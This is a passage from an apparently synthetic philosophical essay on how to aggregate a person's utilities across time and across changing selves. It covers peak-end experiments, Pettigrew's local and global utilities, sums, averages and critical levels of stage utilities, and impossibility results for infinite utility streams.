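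Since v never falls as the reading rises, it can only multiply each reading by a constant, so we can use the area under the original curve. But the fourth condition makes sense only if equal differences between readings represent equal improvements, so that going from 2 to 3 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8.

Like Debreu's theorem, this one begins with a ranking of wholes. If that were just the ranking people reveal by choosing, moment utility would still depend on preference. Kahneman and colleagues instead base it on people's judgements of how good past episodes were. People often make such judgements, which can be right or wrong, as in grammar or deductive reasoning. Alternatively, we can think of total utility as what a benevolent social planner would try to maximise. They add that we need a separate value judgement to decide whether experience is the right criterion in a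 given case. Even if Edgeworth's machine drew the curve, we would still have to make that judgement and decide how to trade intensity against length.

### Cold water and colonoscopies

In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and three other researchers tested whether people choose the episode with less pain. In one trial, each participant held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. The order was reversed for half of the participants. The researchers then told participants that they would have to repeat one of the trials and let them choose which.

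The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more, but 22 of the 32 participants in the main experiment chose to repeat it. All 32 had recorded their pain continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. Of the 21 whose pain fell by at least two points during the last 30 seconds of the long trial, 17 chose that trial. Only 5 of the other 11 did. In a replication with 37 new participants who didn't record their pain, 65 per cent chose the long trial.

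Among the 21, average pain fell from 8.5 after 60 seconds to 4.4 after 90. If it fell steadily, the extra 30 seconds added about 194 (pain level times seconds) to the area under the pain curve. But people seem to remember an episode roughly by the average of its worst moment and its end, which Kahneman and colleagues call the peak-end rule. If the pain was at its worst after 60 seconds, this average is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one, so by this rule the extra pain makes the memory better.

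The participants don't seem to have enjoyed the ending or wanted to prove that they could endure more. They all took their hands out quickly once they were allowed to, none described the last part as pleasant, and their relief was greater after the short trial. Most could also correctly say how long the trials had lasted. The result held for unpleasant sounds too, as people preferred repeating ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 to repeating the first ten seconds alone.

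Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar pattern in how patients remembered the pain of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later judged the total amount of pain. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes. The later judgements correlated at 0.67 with the average of the worst and final ratings, but at only 0.03 with the length of the procedure.

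For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort instead, and the peak-end average of these estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements. Kahneman and colleagues treat this as evidence that people share a common scale. It is some evidence, because the correlation would be lower if each patient used the numbers very differently. But adding a constant to all the observer's estimates wouldn't change the correlation, so the correlation doesn't help us find the scale's zero point.

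The researchers then tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure by making it longer. In a randomised trial with 682 patients, published in full in 2003, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for half of the patients, without telling them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the patients who had the extra minute rated the whole procedure as significantly less bad.

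This doesn't show that the extra minute made the patients' lives worse overall. A better memory might make the next appointment less frightening, so a minute of mild discomfort could prevent hours of dread. The trial was partly meant to test whether patients would be more willing to return. To use the integral properly, we would have to extend the curve to include these later feelings. The choice of the long cold-water trial is harder to defend this way, because few people will dread cold water for years afterward.

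Someone could still argue that the cold-water participants preferred less pain and were mistaken about which trial had less. In unpublished experiments, people who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial almost always chose the short one. But when they judged the descriptions one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule and rated some episodes with extra pain as better. As with the French dinners, people's answers depend on how the question presents the options.

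Calling the choice of the long trial a mistake also requires a measure of pain that is independent of that choice. The ratings people made during the trial provide one, so they can measure something real even though the area under their curve doesn't describe what people prefer when they choose from memory.

People's expectations are no more reliable. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish mischoices, where people fail to choose what leads to the best experience, from mispredictions, where they misjudge what will make them happy. In experiments from 1992, participants couldn't predict how their taste for ice cream, yogurt or music would change as they repeatedly ate or listened to it over a week. So we can't rely on what someone would choose in advance for a given period to tell us how she will feel during it.

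### Valuing at a time

Moment utility also leaves out much of what people care about. Chinara wants there to be a finished book, but the days she spends writing it may feel no better than neutral. A record of her feelings would not capture what makes the writing worthwhile to her. Pettigrew takes local utilities to measure how strongly a person values outcomes at a particular time, whether or not those outcomes are feelings. These local utilities are self utilities because they concern whole histories.

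Whether there is such a strength to measure depends on what utilities are. For a constructivist, preferences come first. If someone's preferences satisfy suitable axioms, we can represent them with utilities and probabilities, and having those utilities is just having those preferences. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes expected utility on this view as a mathematical construct. For a realist, utilities and degrees of belief come first, and preferences between options result from them.

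Pettigrew chooses realism partly because it fits the way people deliberate. If Aneri learns that the conservation job involves less freedom than she thought, she changes her beliefs and then likes the job less. On the constructivist view, her preferences change first and we then represent them with different numbers, which seems to get the order wrong. But this argument supports the reality of beliefs and desires better than it supports the claim that desires have exact strengths, since Aneri can reason this way without having any numbers in mind.

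One can also be a realist about preferences without being a realist about utilities. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as states of mind but leave open whether utilities are real degrees of wanting or just a convenient summary. They suggest that utilities may be real because a brain might find a utility function easier to store than a separate preference for each pair of outcomes. For 100 outcomes, it would need to store 100 numbers rather than 4,950 preferences.

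Pettigrew describes the strength of a desire by its effects. Someone who wants something more strongly hopes for it more, is more disappointed if she doesn't get it, and takes greater risks for it. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who says we can be fairly sure that a person values a university education very highly if he risked his life to escape a government that had tried to keep him out of university.

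Values in this sense can change, so Pettigrew distinguishes them, as local utilities, from the global utilities a person should use to make a decision. Her global utilities may take account of what she values at other times. In one of his examples, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his pension to charity once he retires. Fernando wants to accept, but he can't reverse the decision later, and he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

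Suppose that the scheme also lets him give 5 per cent, and that we can measure his present and future values on the same scale. If he weights his present values three times as heavily as his future ones, we get the following numbers.

| Share for charity | Present local utility | Local utility in retirement | Global utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 5 per cent | 8 | 8 | 8 |
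| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

He should give 5 per cent, although his present local utility is highest for giving 10 per cent.

### Moss's challenge

Sarah Moss raised the objection we met at the start, that a person's present utilities already include whatever weight she wants to give her later values. If so, Fernando's present utilities in the table are 7.5, 8 and 2.5, not 10, 8 and 0, which leave out something that matters to him. He doesn't need a rule for combining his present and future values, because under the ordinary theory he should already maximise his present utilities. His future values are among the facts he takes into account, like the future cost of living.

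Pettigrew concedes that this holds if constructivism is true. A constructivist derives Fernando's utilities from his preferences. Fernando prefers giving 5 per cent to giving 10, so numbers that rank 10 per cent first don't represent his preferences.

But even if constructivism is true, one can still ask whether the weights are right. Suppose Fernando hasn't yet decided how much his future values should count, and so has no settled preference between giving 5 and 10 per cent. Telling him to maximise the utilities that represent his preferences doesn't help, because he won't have those utilities until he has decided.

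Burri imagines Fernanda, who now wants to spend part of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that she will later prefer to give the money to charity. Burri argues that she could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. If Fernanda settles on preferences that give those values no weight, her preferences can still satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory, but we can sensibly ask whether she should have different ones.

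A constructivist can agree that this is a good question but deny that it belongs to decision theory, which has to start from some preferences or other. That seems a reasonable division of work. But then Moss's challenge changes Fernando's problem from how he should combine his utilities to which preferences he should have, without solving it.

To answer that question, he still needs to know what he values apart from his concern for his retired self. Suppose his retired self will give no weight to his present values. If we took the global utilities in the table as his present values and combined them with his future values in the same proportions, we would count his retired self twice, and his future values would get a weight of 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 = 7/16 instead of the 1/4 he intended.

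Pettigrew replies to Moss as a realist. He thinks his examples make it clear that people have values that change, and that we then need a further set of values for making decisions. But realism alone doesn't show that a person has two sets of values at one time. A realist could agree with Moss that Fernando has only one set of utilities, which produces his preferences and already includes his concern for his retired self. To resist this, we need a reason to think that what Fernando values now is a separate state from what he wants all things considered.

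Some of Pettigrew's other cases give a reason to let local utilities measure something other than preference. Giang values seriousness and sees no value in frivolity, but he would like to be someone who values frivolity a little more. He can recognise what he values and still disagree with it to some extent. Moss could include this wish in Giang's present utilities too. But if we had only the combined utilities, we couldn't distinguish the values he wants to change from his wish to change them, so we couldn't say that he wants to change his values.

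### A utility that guides no choice

Even if Fernando's present local utilities are real, they might not have a determinate scale, which affects what he should do. Suppose his present local utility for giving 5 per cent is 5 rather than 8. He still ranks the three options the same way, but the global utility of giving 5 per cent falls from 8 to 5.75, so he should give 10 per cent.

We normally find utilities by offering someone lotteries. Suppose Fernando's present local utilities are 10 for giving 10 per cent, 8 for giving 5 per cent and 0 for giving nothing. By those utilities, giving 5 per cent should be as good as a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of giving 10 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of giving nothing. But Fernando makes real choices using his global utilities. He likes 5 per cent best, so he would refuse every lottery between the other two options. His choices reveal the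 global utilities in the last column of the table, not the local ones in the first.

In everyday life, we can often measure how much someone likes something even when other considerations affect their choice. Suppose a woman likes Thai food best but books an Italian restaurant because her friend prefers it. She still likes Thai food best, and we can find out how much she likes it by seeing what she chooses when she eats alone.

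We could similarly ask which lotteries Fernando would accept if he knew that his values would never change. His present and future local utilities would then be the same, and any weighted average of them would equal that same utility. If he would swap the 5 per cent option for a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of giving 10 per cent, but not for any worse lottery, his local utility for the 5 per cent option is 8. The local utility would then still express a preference, though a hypothetical one. A constructivist could accept it too.

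This test assumes that his present values would be the same if he expected to keep them. That may be false if he wants to give to charity partly to stop himself becoming selfish. The test also works badly for Aneri, because taking the police job will change her values. If we ask her to imagine joining the police without changing her values, she will imagine a frustrating career. But she is considering a career in which she comes to value conformity much more and isn't frustrated. We want to know how much she values that career now, but the test measures how much she values the frustrating one.

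We could instead ask Aneri to imagine the change and ignore what her later self will think of it. She may well be able to say that, by her present values, she would rather be a conservation officer. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that someone can want the world to be a certain way even if wanting it affects none of their choices, so we shouldn't dismiss her answer just because she won't act on it. But it is much less clear that she could say whether the job is as good as a 70 or an 80 per cent chance of some better career, while ignoring a later self whose opinion she cares about.

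Aneri's hopes and disappointments might help us measure her local utilities. Pettigrew compares the lottery method to a thermometer, which usually works but sometimes misfires, and he denies that the method defines the strength of a desire. If a thermometer breaks, though, we can use another one. The risks Aneri takes can't show the strength of local utilities that she sets aside whenever she decides, so we have to rely on her emotions. These may show that she would be more disappointed to lose one job than another, but they probably won't show that she would be exactly twice as disappointed. Her disappointment might also reflect surprise or wounded pride. If nothing else about her fixes the size of the gap between the jobs, her local utilities have an order but only a rough scale, and some weighted averages of them will have no definite value.

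## Should stage utilities be summed, discounted or averaged?

If a decision can't affect how long a history lasts, the sum and the average of stage utilities rank the options the same way, since the average is the sum divided by the number of stages. If the decision can affect the length, the rankings may differ. A sum then needs a zero point, which has to reflect a view about whether it is better to go on or stop. An average needs no zero point, but it often favors options that few people would want.

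Some local utilities may have only a rough scale, but suppose that we know someone's stage utilities and that a difference of 1 means the same in every period.

### Where to put zero

Adding the same constant to every stage utility changes no decision when all histories are equally long, but it can when lengths differ, as with the two films. In *Aggregating utility across time*, Schwarz compares a long life of eleven stages at 1 with a short life of one stage at 10. The long life is better by 11 to 10. If we subtract 2 from every stage, the totals become −11 and 8, and the short life is better. Subtracting any number greater than 0.1 reverses the order.

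The same thing can happen to a program that learns from rewards. Suppose a robot gets 10 for leaving a maze and −1 for each step it takes. A 5-step route then totals 5, and a 9-step route totals 1. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the totals become 15 and 19, and the robot will take the longer route.

We could try to make all histories equally long by adding blank stages to the short ones. The short life then has one stage at 10 and ten blanks. If blanks are worth 0 and we subtract 2 from every stage, including the blanks, the long life totals −11 and the short life −12, so the long life is still better. But we had to decide that a blank is worth 1 less than a barely tolerable stage. We can't infer this from the original numbers, which only represent comparisons between lived stages.

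Discounting doesn't remove the problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, the long life is worth about 6.9 and the short one 10, so the short life is better. Even an endless life with a utility of 1 at every stage would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. But adding 1 to the utility of every stage reverses the ranking, because the long life is then worth about 13.7 and the short one 11.

Discounting also favours the short life for a strange reason. The long life seems worse because it is barely tolerable, but discounting only reduces the value of stages that come late. It would reduce a wonderful stage with utility 10 to about 3.5 if it came in the eleventh period.

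One could defend the discount factor as a chance of survival. If there is a 10 per cent chance after each stage that the history will end, the expected value of an undiscounted sum gives each stage 0.9 times the weight of the one before. This is a good reason to count later stages for less, but it assumes that stages that never happen are worth 0, so we still need to know what level of stage utility counts as zero.

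### Averages

The ranking of lives by average utility doesn't depend on where we set the zero. The long life averages 1 and the short one 10, so the short life ranks higher. It still ranks higher if we subtract 2 from every stage utility, which changes the averages to −1 and 8.

However, Schwarz points out that averaging also prefers a long and terrible life, with every stage at −10, to a single stage at −11. It gives odd advice about extending a good life too. Suppose someone has had six stages at 10 and can add either one miserable stage at −5 or three decent stages at 3:

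| History | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Six stages at 10 | 60 | 10 |
| Six stages at 10, then one at −5 | 55 | 7.86 |
| Six stages at 10, then three at 3 | 69 | 7.67 |

Averaging favours the miserable stage because there is only one. Schwarz accepts that someone might have these preferences but denies that rationality requires them.

An extra stage raises the average if and only if it is better than the average so far. Under averaging, whether a 70-year-old should accept treatment that would give her five decent years therefore depends on how happy her childhood was. The extra years may lower her average if it was wonderful and raise it if it was wretched. Adding a year at −8 would even count as improving a life that has averaged −10. It is hard to believe that the past matters to such decisions in this way, though it can matter in others.

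### Critical levels

Economists who compare populations of different sizes face a similar problem, because adding a person to a population is rather like adding a stage to a life. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, favour rules that subtract a fixed critical level, α, from each person's lifetime utility. In the simplest version, the value of a population is

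(u_1 − α) + (u_2 − α) + ... + (u_n − α).

Adding someone whose lifetime utility is exactly α makes the population neither better nor worse, as long as nobody else is affected.

We can apply the same formula to the stages of one life. A critical level of 0 gives Schwarz's first pair of totals, 11 and 10, and a critical level of 2 gives his second pair, −11 and 8. Choosing a critical level for stages is therefore the same as choosing which level to call zero. If we add 5 to every stage utility and to the critical level, the totals stay the same.

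A critical level above zero means more for populations, because zero already has a meaning. Blackorby and colleagues assign a lifetime utility of 0 to a life that is as good for the person as one without any experiences. They want α to be positive to avoid what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. If α is 0, 2,000 people with a utility of 1 are better than ten people with a utility of 100, because the totals are 2,000 and 1,000. If α is 2, each person with a utility of 1 counts as −1, so the ten happy people are better.

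The rule must subtract α from each person's lifetime utility. Suppose α is 2 and two people have lifetime utilities of 4 and 1. The total is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. If the second person died early and her lifetime utility fell to 0, the total would be (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0. If she had never existed, it would have been 2. So under this rule it is better not to create her, but worse to end her life early once she exists. If we instead subtracted 2 from every year of her life, a year at 1 would count as −1, and the total would be higher if she died before it.

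John Broome's 2004 book *Weighing Lives* therefore uses two levels, as Cullity explains in his review. The first is the level at which it is neither better nor worse for someone to go on living. Broome sets this at zero and takes the value of a life to be the sum of the values of its stages. The second is the lifetime value at which adding a new person is neutral, and he subtracts it once for each person.

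We need the first level for stages. If stage utilities measure wellbeing, it is the level at which another year stops being good for someone. If they represent her preferences, it is the level at which she doesn't mind whether she gets another such year. In both cases we find the zero by comparing a longer history with a shorter one.

This only works if the neutral level is the same whatever else happens in her life. Suppose she would think that a mediocre decade spoiled a brilliant career, but would welcome one if she had only had bad decades. Then there is no single level at which she is indifferent about continuing, and we can't represent her preferences by adding stage utilities.

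*A Life Worth Living* (2004), a chapter of Broome's book, rejects the view that extending a life is neutral at every level of wellbeing. If an extra year at level 10 were as good as no extra year, and so were an extra year at level 1, then the two years would be equally good, which they obviously aren't. Broome says we may attribute the view to Epicurus, who argued that death generally doesn't harm the person who dies.

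Finding the neutral level doesn't fully answer Schwarz's complaint about long lives. Suppose it is 2 on his original scale. A stage at 2.1 then counts for 0.1, so a life of 81 such stages is worth 8.1, more than the short life's 8. We could raise the level again, but then more lives would count as worse the longer they went on. A defender of sums can reply that each of the 81 stages is worth having and that we are bad at imagining the total of many small goods. But someone can agree that each stage is worth having and still deny that any number of them would make up for losing the stage at 10. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, suggests that the objections to adding up small benefits across people sometimes apply within one life too.

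### The neutral level in practice

The choice of zero can greatly affect decisions about health and aid. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares ways of improving people's wellbeing, gives the example of saving someone who will live for another 30 years with a life satisfaction of 7 out of 10. Saving them is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 units if the neutral point, the score treated as zero, is 5, and 150 units if it is 2.

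Survey estimates of the neutral point range from 0.56 to 6.05. The lowest comes from asking 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point on the ladder life becomes worse than dying. The highest comes from asking 101 people for the minimum level acceptable for living an extra year. In the institute's own pilot survey, the average answer was 1.26 when people were asked at what level life is no longer worth living, and 5.30 when they were asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance.

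These two questions may have different correct answers. Kahneman and colleagues set zero at experiences that feel neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which roughly answers the second question, while Broome's zero answers the first. Someone might want to live through slightly unpleasant years to finish a book or see her children grow up. Each such year counts against continuing if we set zero by how she feels. Setting it by her preferences makes those years count in favour, but then the total no longer measures how much pleasure her life contains.

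Adding up a whole country's wellbeing year by year also ignores how long each person lives. In an example from Broome's talk *Population, separability, and discounting*, two people are alive in every year, and everyone is always equally well off. People live for two years in one version of the country and for four in the other. Each year looks the same in both, so any rule that values each year separately and then combines the results must rank the two versions equally. Broome thinks the longer lives are better.

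*The value of living longer* shows that including each person's life expectancy in her wellbeing for every year doesn't always help. Suppose that two countries each have two people alive at any time. In the first, everyone lives for two years. In the second, one person lives for three years, and the other place is filled by a succession of people who live for one year each. The total life expectancy of the people alive is always four years in both countries. But over six years, twelve years of life are divided among six people in the first country and eight in the second. The yearly totals don't reflect this difference because people who live longer are counted in more years. Broome's talk offers the better solution of subtracting the neutral level for a new life in the year when the person comes into existence. A country with shorter lives has more newcomers, so its yearly values are lower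 on average.

### Rising and falling lives

Two equally long lives with the same total utility may not seem equally good. Velleman (2015), in *Well-Being and Time*, imagines one life that begins with a deprived childhood and ends in success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins happily and ends in misery. If the first life has four stages with utilities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the second has the same utilities in reverse, both total 20 and average 5, and discounting later stages favours the second. Velleman thinks that most people would consider the first life better.

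He also argues that if a life's value were the sum of the values of its stages, a bad childhood would permanently lower how good the life could become. But when we read about a bad childhood in the first chapters of a biography, we don't think it has already limited how good the person's life can be.

A defender of sums could say that we haven't really imagined equal totals. We may be assuming, for example, that success feels better in middle age than in childhood. Velleman doubts this, because people who prefer the improving life usually say that it is better for a life to improve, other things being equal, rather than that old age has higher highs or lower lows.

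But as with rising salaries, a taste for improvement doesn't have to conflict with adding stage utilities. Suppose someone adds up the four stages and then adds half of every rise from one stage to the next and subtracts half of every fall. The improving life is worth 20 + 3 = 23, and the other is worth 20 − 3 = 17. The rises and falls between the stages cancel out except for the first and last levels, so her formula is

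x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + ½(x_4 − x_1) = ½x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 1½x_4.

This is still a sum of stage utilities, with less weight on the first stage and more on the last. The value she places on a life isn't the sum of the wellbeing in it, which is what Velleman wanted to show, but her preferences are separable.

Velleman's other examples are harder to handle this way. In one life, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the same ten years lead to a happier stage of the same marriage. The person is equally well off at every moment in both lives, but in the second, she can see the bad years as the foundation of her happiness. Velleman thinks this may make the second life better. No weights on the years can explain the difference, because both lives have the same levels of well-being in the same order.

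For this reason Velleman also rejects the simpler explanation that later goods count for more. He imagines a politician who can have ten years of success in his thirties or his fifties and knows nothing else about his life. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent until he knew whether the success would be the culmination of a long struggle or come before a sudden decline.

One reply is that the later years of the marriage change how good the earlier ones were. Broome suggests that if a long project eventually succeeds, working on it may have been good for the person all along. The first ten years are then better in the second life, so the totals differ. Cullity objects that Nelson Mandela's life may be better because he triumphed over his imprisonment, but it is hard to accept that being in prison was therefore good for him at the time. We would also have to judge the whole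 life first and then divide the result among its years, so the sum wouldn't help us judge the life.

Another reply accepts that the moments are equally good but denies that the story matters. A chapter also called *Well-Being and Time* defends adding up the good and bad in a life, and lets narrative count only when it affects experience. In real life it often does, since people may regret a failed marriage for years or take pride in struggles that succeeded. These feelings may be hard to leave out when we imagine two lives with equal moments.

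This reply seems reasonable if we want to measure how pleasant a life was. But if the stage utilities are meant to represent a person's preferences, we can't tell her that her story doesn't matter. If she would rather save her first marriage than be equally happy in a second one, a sum that ignores the difference misrepresents what she wants.

### Histories that never end

Summing can fail to rank endless histories, even though they are all equally long. A history with a utility of 1 in every period and one with a utility of 2 in every period both have infinite totals, so summing doesn't rank the second higher. Discounting does, since with a factor of 0.9 they are worth 10 and 20, but it gives earlier periods more weight.

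In 1965 the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing the totals up to each period instead. One history overtakes another if its running total is higher from some period onwards. Take the histories

- 10, 1, 1, 1, ... and
- 0, 2, 2, 2, ...

The first has the higher running total for ten periods. The totals are equal after eleven, at 20 each, and the second's is higher from then on, so the second is better. The zero point doesn't matter here, because adding a constant to every period changes both running totals equally.

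But the rule doesn't rank two histories if neither stays ahead of the other. If one has utilities 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and the other has 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ..., the first history's running total is ahead by 1 after every odd period and behind by 1 after every even one.

Another option is the long-run average, the limit of the average over the first n periods as n grows. This correctly ranks the history of 2s above the history of 1s. But it is unaffected by anything that happens for a limited time. A million years of agony followed by 1s forever has the same long-run average as 1s from the start. Some histories also have no long-run average. If one period at 1 is followed by two at 0, four at 1, eight at 0 and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3.

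We might hope to find a better rule, but there are limits to what any rule can do. Consider two conditions:

- If one history is better than another in some period and worse in none, it is better overall. (Economists call this the Pareto principle.)
- Exchanging the utilities of two periods makes a history neither better nor worse.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete and transitive ranking of endless histories satisfies both conditions if it must also be continuous, which here means that tiny changes in every period can't make the ranking jump. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity but asked for a function that gives better histories higher numbers. They showed that no such function can satisfy both conditions. We can prove this using only histories whose utilities are all 0 or 1:

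1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order and assign one to each period. For any number r between 0 and 1, let H(r) be the history with a utility of 1 in the periods whose fraction is below r and 0 in the others.
2. Let H⁺(r) be the same history with its first 0 raised to 1. By the Pareto principle it must get a higher number than H(r), so there is a gap between their two numbers.
3. Now take a larger number s. H(s) has a 1 wherever H(r) does, and infinitely many more. If it has a 0 in the period where we raised H(r), we can exchange that 0 with one of the additional 1s. The result is at least as good as H⁺(r) in every period and better in some, so H(s) must get a higher number than H⁺(r).
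4. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Every gap on the number line contains a fraction, so each value of r would have a fraction of its own. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

Discounting violates the second condition, and the long-run average violates the first. The overtaking rule satisfies both but doesn't rank every pair of histories. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no function can give one history a higher number than another whenever the first overtakes the second. In 1980, Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that complete rankings satisfying both conditions exist, but Basu and Mitra's result implies that they can't be represented by numbers.

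Calculating an expected value, as we do for decisions under uncertainty, requires numerical utilities. Someone who maximises the expected value of a global utility over all endless histories must either treat some improvements as worthless or care about when good things happen. The second option may be acceptable for one person's plans, since she need not be impartial between her own years. It is harder to accept if the periods are generations, because discounting then gives people less weight for being born later.

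### Valuing the whole history

After rejecting sums and averages, Schwarz returns to the other way of modelling the chess player, which treats the entire sequence of stages as the outcome. If a person's preferences change over time, only those she has when she makes the first choice count. She should predict her later choices as she would predict someone else's, so every sequence of decisions becomes a single decision about what to do now.

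Assigning utilities to whole histories solves the problems with sums and averages. Someone can rationally prefer either the short happy life or the long, barely tolerable one. Subtracting 2 from her utilities lowers each history's utility by 2, whatever its length, so the ranking stays the same. She can also care whether her life improves or her first marriage survives. The chess player can enjoy her unfamiliar position at move 23, and we don't have to say what that position is worth by itself.

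But we then lose the advantage of stage utilities, because with ten periods and two possibilities in each, we again need 1,024 utilities, unless her preferences satisfy conditions like separability. Like the advice to Fernando to maximise his present utilities, the proposal also doesn't help someone who hasn't yet decided how to weigh a longer life against a better one. And since only her present preferences count, it matters a great deal when she decides, particularly if she expects her preferences to change.

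Schwarz recommends a similar change in ethics. If utilitarians add up wellbeing across every stage of everyone's life, someone whose choice affects nobody else is morally required to choose the long, barely tolerable life over the short happy one. He finds this incredible and thinks utilitarians should value whole lives instead. The critical-level rule for populations already does this, since it starts from lifetime utilities and can leave open how they depend on the stages.

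He thinks we can't avoid the problem in the same way when we evaluate beliefs. In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued that we should plan to update our beliefs by conditionalization, which means adopting the probabilities we previously assigned on the supposition that what we have now learned is true. They argued that this maximises the expected accuracy of our future beliefs. But if accuracy matters at more than one future time, we have to combine the accuracy of our beliefs at those times.

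Suppose a fair coin will land tonight while a woman sleeps. If it lands heads, she will die soon after waking up and have only one more state of belief. If it lands tails, she will have 99 more. Let x be the probability she gives to heads when she wakes, and measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between her probability and the truth.

First, suppose she will soon realise that she has survived. If the coin landed tails, only the first of her 99 states is inaccurate, so her average inaccuracy is x²/99. If the coin landed heads, her average inaccuracy is (1 − x)². The expected average is ½(1 − x)² + ½x²/99, which is lowest when x is 0.99. By this standard, she should plan to wake up almost certain that the coin landed heads.

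Suppose that if the coin lands tails, she will forget that heads would have killed her, so she keeps the same probability x for heads for the rest of her life. The expected total inaccuracy is ½(1 − x)² + ½ × 99x², which is lowest when x is 0.01. If we go by totals, she should plan to wake up almost certain that the coin landed tails.

Both recommendations seem clearly wrong, because she has no evidence about the coin when she wakes. In a practical decision, she could reject both rules and choose the history she prefers. Schwarz doesn't think she can do the same with beliefs, though he says little about why. One reason may be that what she ought to believe about the coin doesn't depend on which sequence of beliefs she would like to have.

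If we count only her first belief state after waking, the expected inaccuracy is ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is lowest at x = ½, as it should be. But Schwarz sees no reason to count the accuracy of her next state and ignore the accuracy of the one after that.

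## How should the utilities of a person's different selves be combined?

A weighted average of the utilities that a person's selves assign to whole histories seems to be the best way to combine them. It gives both her present and her later values some influence, and it handles cases that simpler rules can't. But the arguments for it do very little to determine the weights, and the answer usually depends on them.

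### Counting each self only in its own time

The simplest rule lets each self judge only the period it lives through. If v(s,t) is again the value that the self at time s gives to what happens at time t, the rule adds up v(1,1), v(2,2) and so on.

As we saw, this leaves out what matters most to Chinara, the would-be novelist. Suppose there are only two periods, and that if she writes her book in the first, it will exist in the second, when she will hardly care about it.

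| | v(1,1) | v(1,2) | v(2,1) | v(2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Not writing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the rule, writing scores 0 + 1 = 1 and not writing scores 2 + 2 = 4, so she shouldn't write. The rule leaves out the 10, which is her whole reason for writing.

If each self instead judges the whole history by adding up its own values, the first self gives writing 10 and not writing 4, while the second gives writing 1 and not writing 4. With equal weights, writing gets 5.5 and not writing gets 4. Writing scores higher whenever the first self's weight is more than 1/3.

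The simple rule is defensible when v(1,2) only anticipates how the second self will feel, as when someone wants chocolate on Friday because she will enjoy it then. Counting v(1,2) would then count the second self's feelings twice. But Chinara knows she will stop caring, so she isn't forecasting her later feelings. The rule also gives no value to what happens after someone's death, because no self is alive to judge it, though people who write wills do care about that.

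### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew proposes that the global utility of a history h should be

G(h) = w_1 U_1(h) + w_2 U_2(h) + ... + w_n U_n(h),

where U_1 to U_n are the utilities of the past, present and future selves who exist in h. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected global utility, according to her present beliefs.

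She uses only her present beliefs because all her selves want their beliefs to be true. If her present beliefs are rational, they already take account of what she knows about her past and future ones. Pettigrew compares her to someone deciding on behalf of a group. The other members can complain if the decider considers only her own values, but not if she relies on her own well-informed beliefs.

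Suppose that joining the police is worth 4 to Aneri now and 8 to the police officer she would become, while the conservation job is worth 7 to her both now and later. If her present self has weight w and her later self has weight 1 − w, the police job gets 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w. This is more than 7 only if w is below 1/4, so she should join the police only if her later self counts for more than three times as much as her present one. In Pettigrew's own illustration, the police job is worth 3 now and 10 later, and conservation is worth 5, so she should join the police if w is below 5/7.

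The calculation never uses the police officer's opinion of conservation work, because only the selves who exist in a history judge that history. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, explains why we might want this. He concludes that, to decide whether someone has lived prudently, we should ask how well each possible life would satisfy the preferences he would have in that life. Bricker rejects a simpler test, which counts someone as prudent if, by the preferences he had over his life, no other life open to him would have been better. Suppose a man takes a pill that makes him a miserable slave and also makes him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that could have happened. He hates his life, but by his own preferences it is the best one available, so the simpler test would count him as prudent.

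His next example resembles Aneri's. A philosopher who loves New York can take a teaching job in rural Wyoming or stay and drive a taxi. If he moves, he will come to prefer rodeos to symphonies, and he will be much more satisfied with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker thinks that moving is the prudent choice, and that it doesn't matter how the taxi driver would feel about Wyoming. In 2006 the philosopher Krister Bykvist drew a similar lesson from a case where a woman will wish she had chosen otherwise whether she marries or stays single. He argued that the feelings that count are the ones she would have about each life while leading it.

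Another of Pettigrew's novelists, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a book. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Suppose that writing is worth 6 to her now and 3 to the self with higher standards, and that not writing is worth 4 both to her now and to the self she would be if she didn't write. If both times get equal weight, writing averages 4.5 and not writing averages 4, so she should write. The self who has written the book might give not writing a 5, but the calculation doesn't use that number. If regret would make her life worse in her own view, the 3 should already reflect that.

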